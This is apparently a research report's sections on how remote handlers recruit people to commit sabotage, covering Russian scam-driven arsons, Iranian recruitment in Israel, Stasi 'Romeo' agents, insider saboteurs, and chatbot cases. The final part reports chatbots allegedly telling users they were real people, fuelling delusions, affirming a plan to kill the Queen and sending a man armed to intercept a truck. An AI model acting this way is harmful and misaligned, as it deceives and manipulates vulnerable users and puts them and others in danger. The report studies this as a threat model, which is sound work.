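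In the most serious case for this report, a 22-year-old in Irkutsk set fire to an electricity substation in the autumn of 2025 on the instructions of phone scammers, cutting off power to 17 apartment blocks and two important public facilities. Police detained him within hours, and he was sentenced to ten years, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Парня из Иркутска осудили на 10 лет за поджог подстанции*. Remote handlers have therefore interrupted a public utility through someone they deceived.

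Nearly all the known targets were things a stranger could walk up to, such as a police car on the street or the front door of an enlistment office. Damaging one of them would not disable a larger system. The callers did not need anyone with a key or a technical skill, so they could easily replace a victim who refused. The cases are good evidence that callers can cause scattered damage from a distance, but much weaker evidence that a caller could get one particular engineer to shut down one particular machine.

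Police usually caught the perpetrators quickly. The Interior Ministry counted 55 crimes between 18 and 26 December 2024, and The Moscow Times (2024) reported 44 arrests. The arrest rate may look higher than it is, because arsonists who are never caught cannot tell police that a scammer was involved. Mediazona lists another 105 attacks with other or undetermined motives, and some of those attackers may have been scam victims. Arrests also did little to stop the callers, who were out of reach and needed only one act from each person.

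### What the arsonists knew

Judges have consistently treated the fires as deliberate crimes. In 23 of the 45 verdicts Mediazona read, they found that the defendant had colluded with the callers. In 26 they found that the callers had deceived the defendant, and in 11 they found both. In one of the polling-station cases, the judge described Natalya Andriyanova as unaware of her accomplice's criminal intent but fully aware that her own actions were criminal.

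These findings weaken the idea of disguised sabotage less than they seem to. A woman who sets fire to a door because she thinks the FSB has ordered it intends to burn the door, so a court can call the act intentional even if she did not knowingly commit sabotage. Thirty-nine of the 45 defendants confessed fully, but their confessions don't settle whether they knew they were committing sabotage, because Mediazona found that they tended to accept the investigators' version even where it contradicted their own testimony.

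Sentences were often light, which suggests that many courts saw some difference between these defendants and political arsonists. Of 56 known verdicts, 30 were suspended sentences and 13 were prison terms. But all five people whose terrorism cases had reached a verdict by January 2025 went to prison. One of them, Ekaterina Babaeva, received 13 years for an attack she carried out with her 17-year-old son and live-streamed to the callers.

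Anyone caught setting a fire has a reason to claim that a scammer tricked them, and some Russians suspect that the arsonists simply took money. According to the state news agency TASS, cited by The Moscow Times, scammers had offered payment to many of those arrested in December 2024. The best evidence of deception is therefore what people said before the fire, when they faced no charges. Romanovskaya told her boss she was working for the FSB, and Degtereva argued with her son.

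Some other cases are closer to knowing sabotage. Several early victims said that the scammers had simply promised to return their money in exchange for an attack. Investigators said that callers persuaded a man in Omsk to borrow 800,000 roubles and transfer the money, then told him that it had gone to a terrorist organisation and that he could avoid prosecution by burning a police car (Moscow 24, *Жителя Омска приговорили к 12 годам колонии за поджог полицейского автомобиля*). The woman in Nizhny Tagil said that she had acted out of fear for her children's lives (Vesti.ru, *Жительница Нижнего Тагила подожгла два здания по указке мошенников*).

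Some of these victims may have understood that setting the fire was wrong. There is too little published testimony to say how many did. If even a few did, then a caller can sometimes get a person to commit sabotage knowingly, at least when that person is desperate to recover a loss or avoid a threat. None of these arsonists, though, set a fire out of affection for the caller.

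## Recruits who refused and insiders who carried out sabotage

Most of the people who set fires for phone scammers in Russia seem to have thought they were helping the authorities. Israelis who carry out tasks for Iranian handlers usually know more about what they are doing. Ynet's *Dozens of Israelis accused of spying for Iran, but only one jailed* quotes Meir Goren, a police commander, as saying that in 99 per cent of cases the suspects know they are dealing with Iran. His figure is probably an impression rather than a count, but if it is even roughly right, the Israeli cases are a better guide than the Russian ones to what people will do knowingly.

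### Israelis who took tasks from Iran

The news site Mako reported in October 2026 that close to 100 Israelis had been arrested in two years on suspicion of working for Iran. It also reported 197 indictments since 7 October 2023 for working for any enemy of Israel, not only Iran. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, counted 25 people indicted for spying for Iran and 120 thwarted incidents in 2025. Most of the Jewish Israelis involved had acted for money.

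Courts had sentenced only eight defendants by October 2026, so most of the details below are prosecutors' claims. At least one indictment contained a serious mistake. Prosecutors said that Asher Binyamin Weiss, a 25-year-old from Bnei Brak, had looked up a nuclear scientist online before photographing his home for an Iranian contact. Ynet's *Iran spy suspect seeks release after Shin Bet error* reports that investigators had misread the computer's clock by three hours. Weiss had searched for the name after taking the photographs, and prosecutors reduced the charge. The indictments' accounts of refusals are probably more reliable, because prosecutors have little reason to invent something that helps the defence.

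The Guardian described several refusals in mid-2025. One recruit photographed a scientist's car but would not attach a tracker to it, and a group refused to find a killer. A hired squad set out to attack a target, reached a guarded gate and drove away.

The recruit who refused the tracker may have been Weiss, although the published accounts of his case do not mention a tracker. The amended indictment accuses him of setting vehicles on fire in several places and putting objects on major roads to disrupt traffic, in exchange for tens of thousands of dollars in cryptocurrency. It also says he refused to kill anyone, make explosives, buy weapons, recruit others or burn a cash machine.

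The squad at the gate seems to have come from a group of seven young men from Beit Safafa in East Jerusalem. Tamari, Fox and colleagues report in *Indictment* that the men planned to murder a nuclear scientist and burn down his house. The Weizmann Institute, where he lived and worked, would not let them in, so two of them photographed the entrance. Prosecutors say the group had already burned vehicles in Jerusalem. It was trying to get guns when police arrested its members. In *Bnei Brak man allegedly tracked nuclear scientist, Lod couple filmed Mossad HQ*, Zitun treats Weiss as a separate suspect whose footage the Iranian agent passed on to this group.

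Elimelech Stern, a 21-year-old religious student, corresponded with a Telegram profile called "Anna Elena". He agreed to hang posters, hide cash and send threatening packages, and hired two people to do some of the work. He refused to commit murder or arson. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, according to Ynet's *Beit Shemesh yeshiva student who spied for Iran sentenced to three years*.

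Ynet reported that four others, all about 17 at the time, carried out dozens of tasks over three months. They punctured car tyres to show they were willing to do operational work. The handlers then proposed more serious tasks, including planting a tracking device, buying weapons and burning vehicles. The teenagers rejected some of these proposals, but some of them kept doing easier jobs for the same handlers, so refusing a task did not necessarily end a recruit's work for a handler.

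Others went further. Crissy's *Spies among us* reports that Vladislav Victorson, 30, burned vehicles and agreed to carry out an assassination and throw a grenade at a house. Ohana and Zitun's *Israeli man arrested for allegedly operating on behalf of Iran* reports that police accused Alexander Granovsky, who had a criminal record for violence, drugs and property offences, of burning eight vehicles. i24NEWS's *Petah Tikva resident suspected of spying for Iran* quotes him as saying, "I need money – they pay and I do it". He later received 13 and a half years under a plea deal, the heaviest sentence so far.

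At least four of the 35 cases that Crissy surveyed in December 2025 involved vehicle arson: those of Victorson, Granovsky, Weiss and the Beit Safafa group. The survey gives no conversion rate because it leaves out everyone who ignored the messages, and Goren says handlers send hundreds of messages until someone responds.

### Haste, easy money or a barrier to violence

The refusals have three obvious explanations. The handlers may have asked for too much too soon, the recruits may have wanted only easy money, or people may be reluctant to hurt others. Each would have different implications for a patient handler.

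Some handlers moved fast. Weiss's asked him to kill someone within about a month of contact. But longer contact did not reliably lead to more serious acts. Rafael and Lala Guliyev, a couple from Lod, worked with Iranian agents from 2021 to 2024. They photographed sensitive sites and watched a scholar's home, but Zitun mentions no physical damage. Fabian reported in *IDF soldier charged over spying for Iran in exchange for cryptocurrency* that an Israeli soldier in contact with Iranian agents for about a year gave them information about bases and call-ups.

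These cases count against the idea that time alone would have led the recruits who refused to agree. They provide little evidence about affection, because a handler who pays for each photograph for three years is still mostly an employer, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the couple or the soldier loved their handlers.

The prices are a better guide to what the recruits wanted. The table shows some offers and what came of them.

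| Task | Offer or payment | What the recruit did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph a street sign | 120 shekels ($34) | Did it | Ynet |
| Photograph a place such as the Weizmann Institute | 500 shekels ($130) | Did it | Tamari and colleagues |
| Set a vehicle on fire | 2,000 shekels ($520) | Did it | Tamari and colleagues |
| Set a vehicle on fire | $3,000 | Refused | Ynet |
| Give the location of an air-defence system | 5,000 shekels ($1,700) | Refused | Ynet |
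| Move a bag that the recruit suspected held explosives | 4,000 shekels ($1,120) | Did it | Ynet |

Stern turned down nearly six times what members of the Beit Safafa group received for the same kind of act, so the size of the payment alone cannot explain who agreed. A handler who needed Stern in particular might have failed even with a generous offer.

Fear of getting caught explains some of the hesitation. Stern worried that he could go to prison for putting a knife in a package. Weiss refused to burn a cash machine, but he probably did not object to damaging property in general, since prosecutors say he burned vehicles. He may have expected the machine to have a camera.

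Roy Mizrahi, a 25-year-old from Nesher, and a friend drove at night to install a camera near the defence minister's home, but gave up when they saw what they took to be a security patrol. Ynet's *Spy suspect sought swingers, found Iranian agents instead* reports that Mizrahi then refused to move the camera elsewhere, but complied after his handler sent him a photograph of his own face and threatened to hand him over to the Israeli authorities. In experiments, small first requests only modestly increase compliance with later ones, but here the earlier tasks had given the handler something to threaten Mizrahi with. After that contact ended, Mizrahi looked for another Iranian handler himself, which suggests he had little objection to the work.

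A friend's objection can also stop a recruit, at least for a while. In December 2025 a stranger on Telegram offered Tamirlan Amshukov money to photograph a restaurant. Elina Kushnirenko, later his co-defendant, talked him out of it by asking what would happen if someone was planning something. Four months later a handler contacted him again, and Amshukov agreed to do photography and surveillance, according to Israel National News.

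Stern and Weiss both refused to kill, even though each had agreed to several other crimes, which suggests a real barrier to violence. But according to JNS's *Three Israelis charged with spying for Iran*, prosecutors allege that two other recruits, young men from Tiberias, agreed to carry out an assassination for a promised payment of hundreds of thousands of shekels and a new life in Iran. Police arrested them as they prepared to travel abroad for weapons training, before they knew whom they were supposed to kill.

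Agreeing to a killing is much easier than carrying one out, and some recruits may never have intended to do what they promised. One defendant in 2026 said he was only trying to "scam" his handler, The Jerusalem Post reported. He had received more than 60,000 shekels and supplied forged secret documents that an accomplice had made with AI. But prosecutors say he also tried to hire people to assault someone and burn a vehicle. It is hard for both handlers and researchers to tell from messages alone whether a recruit is committed or bluffing.

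On balance, the search for easy money explains most of these cases, including many of the refusals. Some recruits also seem to have been unwilling to kill. Recruits were much less reluctant to damage property, and several did so for a few hundred dollars a time, though no one had won their affection.

Hardly any of these recruits had access to important equipment, and handlers seem to have asked those who did for information rather than sabotage. Yuri Eliasfov served in Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system and is accused of sending his handler highly classified footage of it. Doron Buchovza worked as an instrumentation engineer at a chemical plant and tried to sell Iran information, including a claim that he had access to the Dimona nuclear centre. Crissy's account mentions no request to damage anything in either case, so we do not know what either man would have done if a handler had asked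 him to break the equipment he worked with.

### Teenagers and railway equipment in Russia

Young people in Russia have done more physical damage for online handlers than the Israeli recruits have. Mediazona's *Teenage saboteurs* (2026) counts at least 240 people under 18 detained over terrorist attacks and sabotage since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Law enforcement attributed 205 of these cases (85 per cent) to a desire for money, six to scammers and five to opposition to the war. The motive in the rest is unclear.

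Many of the teenagers found the work in Telegram channels and forums that advertise shady jobs. The most common target was a relay cabinet, a box of equipment beside a railway line. Payments started at about 10,000 roubles ($130), though clients often cheated the arsonists and paid nothing. Pavel Khazov and Kosmos Nevolainen, aged 15 and 16, answered an advert and set fire to the cab of an electric locomotive. The explosion threw Khazov onto the tracks. He received nine years in prison and his friend six.

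The clients did not tell the recruits that the law treats such fires as terrorism or sabotage. They usually described the job as insurance fraud, saying that the equipment's owner wanted it burned and would share the payout. In other cases, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia has detained at least 240 minors in terrorism and sabotage cases*, they said they were taking revenge on business rivals.

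These stories disguised the purpose of the fires more than the fires themselves. A teenager who believed the insurance story knew he was destroying equipment and breaking the law, but could think that the owner had agreed and nobody would really lose. He was close to committing sabotage knowingly, but did not know how serious it was. The story about business rivals still involved a victim. Petty crime was evidently a good enough explanation for many recruits, and the clients did not need to spend months building trust.

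Paid recruits still found some crimes more acceptable than others. Stanislav Khamidullin, 22, told a court that his first idea had been to take a job punishing drug couriers whose bosses thought they were stealing. He chose to burn a relay cabinet instead, which he considered "easier than beating someone up". He may have meant that arson took less effort or carried less risk, but his choice fits the idea that recruiters can more easily get people to damage unguarded property than to commit violence.

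A few groups moved from railway equipment to better-protected targets. One began with relay cabinets, a transformer and a locomotive, and two of its members then travelled to the far east of Russia to burn fighter jets, but the authorities uncovered the group. A witness said the client had promised $800,000 for a jet, compared with about $260 for relay cabinets. Other teenagers did set fire to a fighter jet and a helicopter at military airfields. Handlers can therefore sometimes get strangers to damage guarded equipment, though most first-time recruits are caught on the railway.

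Police choose which motive to record, and a teenager may prefer to admit to greed rather than a political motive. The human rights group Memorial says the FSB has used provocation in war-related cases. After the "social experiment" mentioned earlier, the FSB branch claimed to have found ten people in three hours who were willing to do any paid job, including sabotage. It did not say how many people it had approached.

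Russia has also used this method in Ukraine. The Security Service of Ukraine's *Following SSU investigation, another arsonist who acted on russia's behalf sentenced* describes an unemployed man in Kyiv who was looking for easy money on Telegram. He burned a railway signal box for Russia and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

### What seduction obtained for East Germany

Unlike these handlers, East Germany's foreign intelligence service put much effort into building affection. During the Cold War its chief, Markus Wolf, sent male agents to West Germany to begin relationships with single women, many of them secretaries, who worked in ministries and other sensitive offices. The press called the men "Romeos". The service obtained documents through some of these relationships for years.

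Gabriele Gast, the best-known recruit, was an analyst rather than a secretary. She met an East German officer while doing research in Karl-Marx-Stadt in 1968 and fell in love with him. She later joined West Germany's foreign intelligence service, rose to a senior post and passed secrets to the East until her arrest in 1990. She also came to believe in what she was doing and met Wolf several times, so after 20 years it is hard to separate love from conviction as her motive.

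To ease the women's consciences, some of the men claimed to work for a friendly country or for peace research rather than for East Germany. In his memoir, *Man Without a Face*, Wolf describes a devout Catholic who worked as a NATO interpreter and thought her lover belonged to Danish intelligence. When she wanted to confess, Wolf's service supplied a fake priest to absolve her. After Wolf withdrew the lover for security reasons, she never worked as well for a replacement. The romance-baiting syndicates can change the person at the keyboard without the target noticing, but Wolf could not secretly replace a man she knew.

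None of the well-known cases appears to include a request for sabotage, but this is only weak evidence that the women would have refused. Wolf had good reason not to risk a useful source on sabotage. A secretary could photograph documents for ten years, but if she started a fire at the ministry, she would probably lose her job, and perhaps her freedom, within a week.

East Germany prepared for sabotage in the West in case of war. For some of this work it secretly trained members of the West German Communist party, in what became known as the Ralf Forster group. When the state wanted saboteurs, it looked for political believers and trained them in person. This may reflect what East German officials thought sabotage required, but they also needed people who were fit for paramilitary training, and a secretary in Bonn was more useful to them if she stayed in her job.

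The Romeo cases show that affection can sustain years of serious crime, something no experiment has shown. But those relationships included holidays, meals, sex and, in at least one case, a sham wedding, none of which a remote-only handler would have. David Slater's messages to his online contact suggest that a remote relationship can also lead someone to disclose secrets, though his disclosures lasted about two months.

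### Rodney Wilkinson and the Koeberg bombs

In December 1982, four bombs exploded at the Koeberg nuclear power station near Cape Town, which was still under construction. Rodney Wilkinson, who worked there, had planted them. Nobody was killed. The damage delayed the station by about 18 months, and estimates of the cost run to hundreds of millions of rand.

Wilkinson told his story to the journalist David Beresford, who published it in the Mail & Guardian in 1995. Wilkinson was a white South African and former fencing champion who opposed apartheid. While working at Koeberg, he stole a set of building plans. His partner, Heather Gray, encouraged him to offer them to the African National Congress (ANC), which was fighting the apartheid government, and the couple took them to Zimbabwe.

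The ANC checked the plans and asked Wilkinson to carry out the attack himself. By his account he had not expected this and was reluctant, but he agreed and got his job at Koeberg back. The ANC sent operatives to meet him outside South Africa to plan the operation, and it supplied the mines. He smuggled the mines into the plant, set the timers and left the country.

In this case, someone with access to a protected site knowingly damaged it because others had asked him to. It is the clearest case of what trust alone cannot supply, according to Premise 2. He balked at first but then changed his mind, so an insider's initial reluctance need not be final.

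Gray's role is limited evidence for the power of affection. Without her encouragement he might never have approached the ANC, and then there would have been no bombs. But she was a real partner who shared his politics and took some of the risk, not someone pretending to love him to get him to do something he thought was wrong. He opposed apartheid, so he had a reason to want the damage before anyone asked for it, and he had already stolen the plans.

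The meetings in person probably mattered too. They let the ANC test whether Wilkinson was serious and let him see that the organisation was real. He might have accepted the same request by telephone, but he would have had more reason to suspect a police trap, and he would still have needed the mines.

Affection, politics and the ANC each seem to have been necessary, or nearly so, so we cannot say how much each contributed. The case is best read as evidence that a partner can help a sympathetic person to act. We cannot infer from it whether a partner could have persuaded a contented supporter of the government to bomb his own workplace.

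### The turbine at Doel 4

In August 2014 someone drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the steam turbine of Doel 4, a nuclear reactor near Antwerp, Belgium. The turbine overheated and the reactor shut down automatically. The reactor stayed out of service for more than four months. No radiation escaped because the turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, but the repairs and lost production cost the operator more than €100 million.

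Investigators suspected an insider of sabotage, because whoever did it needed access to the area and had to know which valve to open. They have never publicly identified a culprit. The motive could have been a grudge, politics, money or something else, so the case isn't evidence for any one of them.

Doel is still useful for judging how hard such sabotage is. Wilkinson needed mines and an organisation to supply them, but whoever opened the valve at Doel apparently needed only access and knowledge, which a technician at a water plant also has. After the incident, the operator tightened its controls and stopped people from entering some sensitive areas alone. To sabotage equipment in those areas, a handler would have had to persuade two people or deceive one of them.

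### Insiders with a grievance

Most known insider saboteurs seem to have needed no handler. The fullest figures come from *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), a joint study by the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It examined 49 cases between 1996 and 2002 in which insiders had sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure sectors.

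Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 per cent of the cases, and 85 per cent of the insiders had a grievance before they acted. A particular event at work, most often a dismissal, set off 92 per cent of the attacks. These figures overlap, since a dismissal may cause both a grievance and a desire for revenge.

The study covers people who deleted data and disabled networks, not people who wrecked machinery. It also includes only incidents that came to light. An employee who makes threats on his way out and attacks the next night is easier to identify than one who quietly opens a valve, so the true share of saboteurs motivated by grievance may be lower than 84 per cent. Even so, grievance was far more common in the study than in the Israeli cases, where the usual motive was money.

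Sabotage carried out by computer can also be physical. Vitek Boden had worked for a contractor that installed radio-controlled sewage equipment in Maroochy Shire, Queensland. After the council turned him down for a job in 2000, he used a radio and a laptop to interfere with the pumps. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. He received two years in prison.

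Boden's case is some evidence against the view that visible harm to a whole community stops people from damaging a water system. He was angry with the council, and causing pollution was presumably part of his aim. A grievance removes one of the main obstacles to knowing sabotage, because harm to the employer becomes a reason to act.

A dismissed technician may be much more willing to disable a pump, but she no longer has a key to the building. Of the insiders in the CERT study, 59 per cent were former employees when they attacked, and fewer than half still had authorised access. Many got in remotely through accounts that nobody had closed.

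### Comparing the motives

Of the ways remote handlers get people to do damage knowingly, payment has the longest record. It works quickly and requires no affection, and teenagers have burned equipment for little more than $100. But nearly all the targets were cars, cabinets and other things anyone could reach. *The Invisible Front*, published by the Middle East Forum, an advocacy think tank, quotes the Israeli analyst Yossi Melman on the recruits: "There's no ideology here; it's only the money". People with that motive are easy to find, but they will also leave when the job looks too dangerous. A skilled employee with a salary to lose would presumably want far more money, and none of these cases shows how much.

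People recruited through affection have usually supplied secrets for longer than people recruited with money. We know of none who carried out sabotage, mostly because the handlers we know about had better uses for the people who loved them. Premise 2 is therefore less certain than it looks, since we have almost no cases in which a lover asked for sabotage and the target refused.

Grievance is the most common motive among insiders who have damaged their employers' systems, and ideology was behind the most serious act of physical sabotage in this group, at Koeberg. Both motives give people a reason to want the harm itself, and both are hard to create from a distance. Ideology does not always lead people as far as it did at Koeberg. In November 2026 Israeli police accused a man from near Nahariya of offering his services to Iran unpaid, out of ideology and a wish for revenge. According to Ynet's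 Hebrew edition, he photographed bases and police stations. He may have done no more than that because the Iranians asked for nothing else.

A cultivated target may also have one of these other motives. Months of intimate messages give a handler a good chance to learn that she has lost a promotion, hates her manager or owes money, and he can then present sabotage as justice or as a way out of debt. Gray's encouragement of Wilkinson suggests that a trusted person can have a great deal of influence on a target who is already close to acting. If the widow at the water plant were furious with her employer, Giovanni would probably be the first to hear about it, and he would have a much better chance of persuading her than of persuading an equally devoted colleague who liked her job.

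## Physical acts people have carried out for chatbots

The AI systems in the experiments on trust and donations asked for very little, such as installing a harmless app or giving away part of a £1 bonus. Outside the laboratory, a few people have done much more after weeks of talking to a chatbot they loved or confided in. Some travelled to places their chatbot had named, and one seems to have gone armed. As far as anyone knows, nobody built these chatbots to recruit people. They are handlers only in the loose sense that they won someone's affection and, in some cases, told that person what to do.

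### Jonathan Gavalas and the truck near Miami airport

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief business. He died by suicide on 2 October 2025. About two weeks later his father, Joel, searched Jonathan's computer and found conversations with Google's chatbot Gemini that filled roughly 2,000 printed pages. On 4 March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in federal court in California, alleging wrongful death and a defective product.

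According to the complaint, as reported in Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, Jonathan began using Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary things such as shopping advice and video games. On 12 August he tried its voice mode, which responds to emotion in the user's voice, and told Gemini it was "way too real". Within days he upgraded to a premium version for $250 a month. By September Gemini was calling him its husband. It also told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset.

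The first mission came about seven weeks after that voice conversation. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) dates it to 29 September, when Gemini allegedly sent him to a storage site near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot that was to be Gemini's body. He was supposed to stage a "catastrophic accident" and leave no witnesses. The complaint says he drove 90 minutes with knives and tactical gear but found no truck. According to Beck, a reporter for the newsletter Court Watch, Gemini then called off the mission, telling him that the Department of Homeland Security had detected him.

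On 1 October he allegedly went back for a medical mannequin that Gemini had told him was in one of the storage rooms. The door code Gemini had given him did not work, and Gemini told him to withdraw. He died the next day.

The complaint gives one side's account and does not include full transcripts. The Wall Street Journal reviewed transcripts, and its report, republished by To Vima as *Gemini said they could only be together if he killed himself*, supports some of each side's claims. The table lists the evidence for the main claims.

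| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Gemini called him its husband and described a shared future | The complaint, which quotes the conversations |
| Gemini sent him to the storage site twice | The complaint; Google calls the conversations fantasy role-play |
| He went there armed | The complaint, and what he told Gemini, according to To Vima |
| Gemini reminded him that it was an AI | Google, and the transcripts the Journal reviewed |
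| Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks | The complaint |
| He would have attacked the driver | Nobody can know |

The evidence that Gavalas made the first trip seems to come largely from his own messages. Milgram's telephone participants sometimes lied about what they had done, and someone could just as easily lie to a chatbot about having gone somewhere. Gavalas seems unlikely to have been pretending, since he apparently believed he was rescuing his wife. But the trip is less well established than his death or the existence of the conversations.

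### Google's response and the state of the case

Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* offers the company's sympathies and says that Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. It adds that Google designs Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or self-harm, and that its models are not perfect. The transcripts partly support this account. Gemini reminded him several times that it was a language model engaged in role-play, and at times it tried to end the conversation, but the story then resumed.

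The complaint says that when he asked directly whether this was a role-playing experience, Gemini answered no. Both accounts could be true, since 2,000 pages could contain many contradictory answers. Beck reports that, according to Google's lawyers, Gemini also tried to end one conversation out of concern for his safety, and he replied that it had misinterpreted him. If so, he helped keep the story going, and more reminders of the same kind probably would not have changed his mind.

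Google asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026. It argues that the father's claims are about what the chatbot wrote rather than how Google designed it, and so raise First Amendment free-speech questions, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). It also argues that product-liability law is not suited to a chatbot's changing output, and that the father has no basis for his claims under California's unfair-competition law (*Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026), from Mealey's). The judge had not ruled when Beck's report came out that month. Judges generally assume that the alleged facts are true when they consider such a motion, so even a ruling for the family would not establish what happened at the storage site.

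### What the errands suggest about attachment

Affection played a larger part in Gavalas's case than in any of the Russian arson cases. The arsonists wanted to catch criminals, recover their savings or escape prosecution, whereas Gavalas, if the complaint is right, went to get a body for the chatbot he loved. This is the best evidence so far that love for a remote partner can get a person to go to a place where they might commit violence.

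Love was only part of his motive. Gemini had also told him he had an enemy, and he seems to have believed he was fighting a hidden war. A man who believes that may see an attack on a truck as a rescue. His errand falls between knowing and disguised sabotage, because he must have understood that staging a crash could kill someone but was badly wrong about why he was doing it.

Some details resemble the Russian callers' methods. The callers sent forged documents, while Gemini supplied real addresses and company names. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told the Journal that if there had been no building at the address, Gavalas might have realised he was living in a fantasy. The callers told victims to keep their secret from everyone, and Gemini told Gavalas that he could not trust his own father, who employed him and saw him at work every day. His father, Joel, recalled him saying that Gemini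 had convinced him AI could be real, which struck Joel as odd but did not alarm him.

The switch to voice may also have mattered. Researchers in Germany and Denmark have suggested that moving from text to speech could further blur the difference between a chatbot and a person. This is a theory rather than a finding, but it fits the complaint, in which the romance began after he switched to voice.

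How far he would have gone is less clear. The headline of an Associated Press report (O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*) describes him as having resisted the call for a mass-casualty event, but the family's lawyers write that "luckily, no truck arrived", which suggests that only its absence stopped him. He never had to decide whether to hurt a driver standing in front of him, and he might have stopped at that point, as many of Milgram's participants did when they could see the learner. But the first failure did not stop him from going back two days later.

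We also can't tell how much of this Gemini caused. His father and lawyer say he had no known history of mental illness. The Miami Herald found from public records that he was facing a domestic violence charge and the household had stopped paying its mortgage. His wife also wanted a divorce. These troubles may explain why he was so ready to believe in a partner who adored him, though they don't explain why he drove to a storage site to meet a robot.

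### Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He gave himself up without hurting anyone. In 2023 he pleaded guilty to three charges, including one under the Treason Act 1842, and a court sentenced him to nine years.

About three weeks before the break-in, he had signed up to Replika, an app for creating AI companions. He named his companion Sarai, came to see it as his girlfriend and exchanged more than 5,000 messages with it, many of them sexual. The chatbot said it was impressed when he told it he was an assassin. When he said he planned to kill the Queen, it called the plan wise and assured him that he could do it.

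The sentencing remarks indicate that Chail formed the intention to kill before he created Sarai. He wanted revenge for British troops' 1919 massacre of Indians at Amritsar, and had already applied for jobs with the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards to get near the royal family. The judge, Mr Justice Hilliard, found that he had homicidal thoughts and had acted on them before he became psychotic.

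The chatbot may still have made a difference. The court heard psychiatric evidence that Chail was lonely, depressed and suicidal, and that this had made him vulnerable to Sarai's encouragement. Many people who imagine violence never attempt it, and a friend who heard such a plan would usually be alarmed or at least argue. Chail told Sarai about his plan and received approving replies. It is impossible to say whether he would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot, because his preparations were already well under way.

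Chail's case resembles that of Rodney Wilkinson, whose partner, Heather Gray, encouraged him to approach the ANC. In both, a trusted companion backed someone who already had a cause. But Gray had political convictions of her own and could judge whether the ANC was worth approaching, whereas a Replika companion in 2021 tended to agree with whatever its user wrote. An AI that always agrees can strengthen a plan its user already has. To get a technician to disable a pump, it would have to introduce a plan she did not have, and Chail's case is no evidence that it could.

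### Journeys to meet someone who did not exist

Other people have gone on more innocent errands. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old in New Jersey, packed a suitcase and set off for New York to visit "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta had put on Facebook Messenger. Reuters, which published his conversations with his family's help, reported that the chatbot had repeatedly told him it was a real woman and given him an address. He had suffered a stroke years earlier and had recently become confused. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and the family called the police. He went anyway, fell on the way to the train, and died of his injuries three days later.

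Micky Small, who used ChatGPT to work on screenplays, was more sceptical at first. In the spring of 2025 it told her that it was her scribe and had been with her through many lifetimes, and she thought this was crazy. But it persisted, and its messages began to sound compelling, according to OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026). The chatbot eventually told her where and when she would meet her soulmate. She went, but nobody came. It then gave her another place and date, and she went again.

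Small had no known impairment, so her case counts against the idea that only people who are ill or confused will follow a chatbot's directions. But she was going to meet someone she hoped to love, which would not harm anyone else. Like Gavalas, she went a second time after the first prediction had failed. An empty meeting place should count against the chatbot, as a dry well did for the geologists. But a chatbot can explain away the failure, and someone who has built her hopes on the meeting has a strong reason to accept the explanation.

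In several cases of lethal violence, families or prosecutors have pointed to a chatbot, but the link to attachment is weaker or the chatbot did not ask for the act. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old in Connecticut whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her in 2025, are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. They allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, O'Brien reports. Even if a court accepted that allegation, it would establish encouragement, which falls well short of a request to kill.

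A widow is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, reportedly also told the chatbot that he was lonely, depressed and upset about romantic rejection. The suit is mainly about help with planning, and confiding in a chatbot is different from acting for its sake.

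In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered alerting the police. She opened a second account, and in February 2026 she killed eight people in British Columbia, Canada. Nothing OpenAI has said suggests that a chatbot gave her the aim of killing people. The case is more useful as a warning about detection, because she returned to the service with little trouble after OpenAI had noticed the danger and banned her.

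### AI agents that hire people

An AI agent can get someone to run an errand by offering money, without first building a romantic relationship. Agents have already got people to do small physical jobs this way, mostly in experiments set up for that purpose.

In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and could ask staff at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, to restock the shelves for an hourly fee. The staff did so, but they had agreed to the arrangement beforehand, so their compliance shows little except that such an arrangement can work. The model also became confused about its physical limits at one point and told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

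Agents in the AI Village, a public project in which several agents work towards a shared goal, asked more of strangers. In 2025 the project's organisers told them to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. The agents struggled to find a venue and settled on a public park in San Francisco. They advertised for a human host and found a volunteer, and 23 people attended. Everyone knew that AI agents had organised the event, which was surely why many of them came, but that kind of curiosity is a poor motive for damaging a machine.

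RentAHuman, where agents can post jobs, is closer to an open market. Reece Rogers, a Wired journalist, offered himself for hire there in February 2026 and earned nothing. At first no agent approached him, even after he lowered his price. The jobs he then applied for were mostly publicity for AI start-ups. One was to deliver flowers to an AI company, and he dropped it when he realised it was a marketing stunt.

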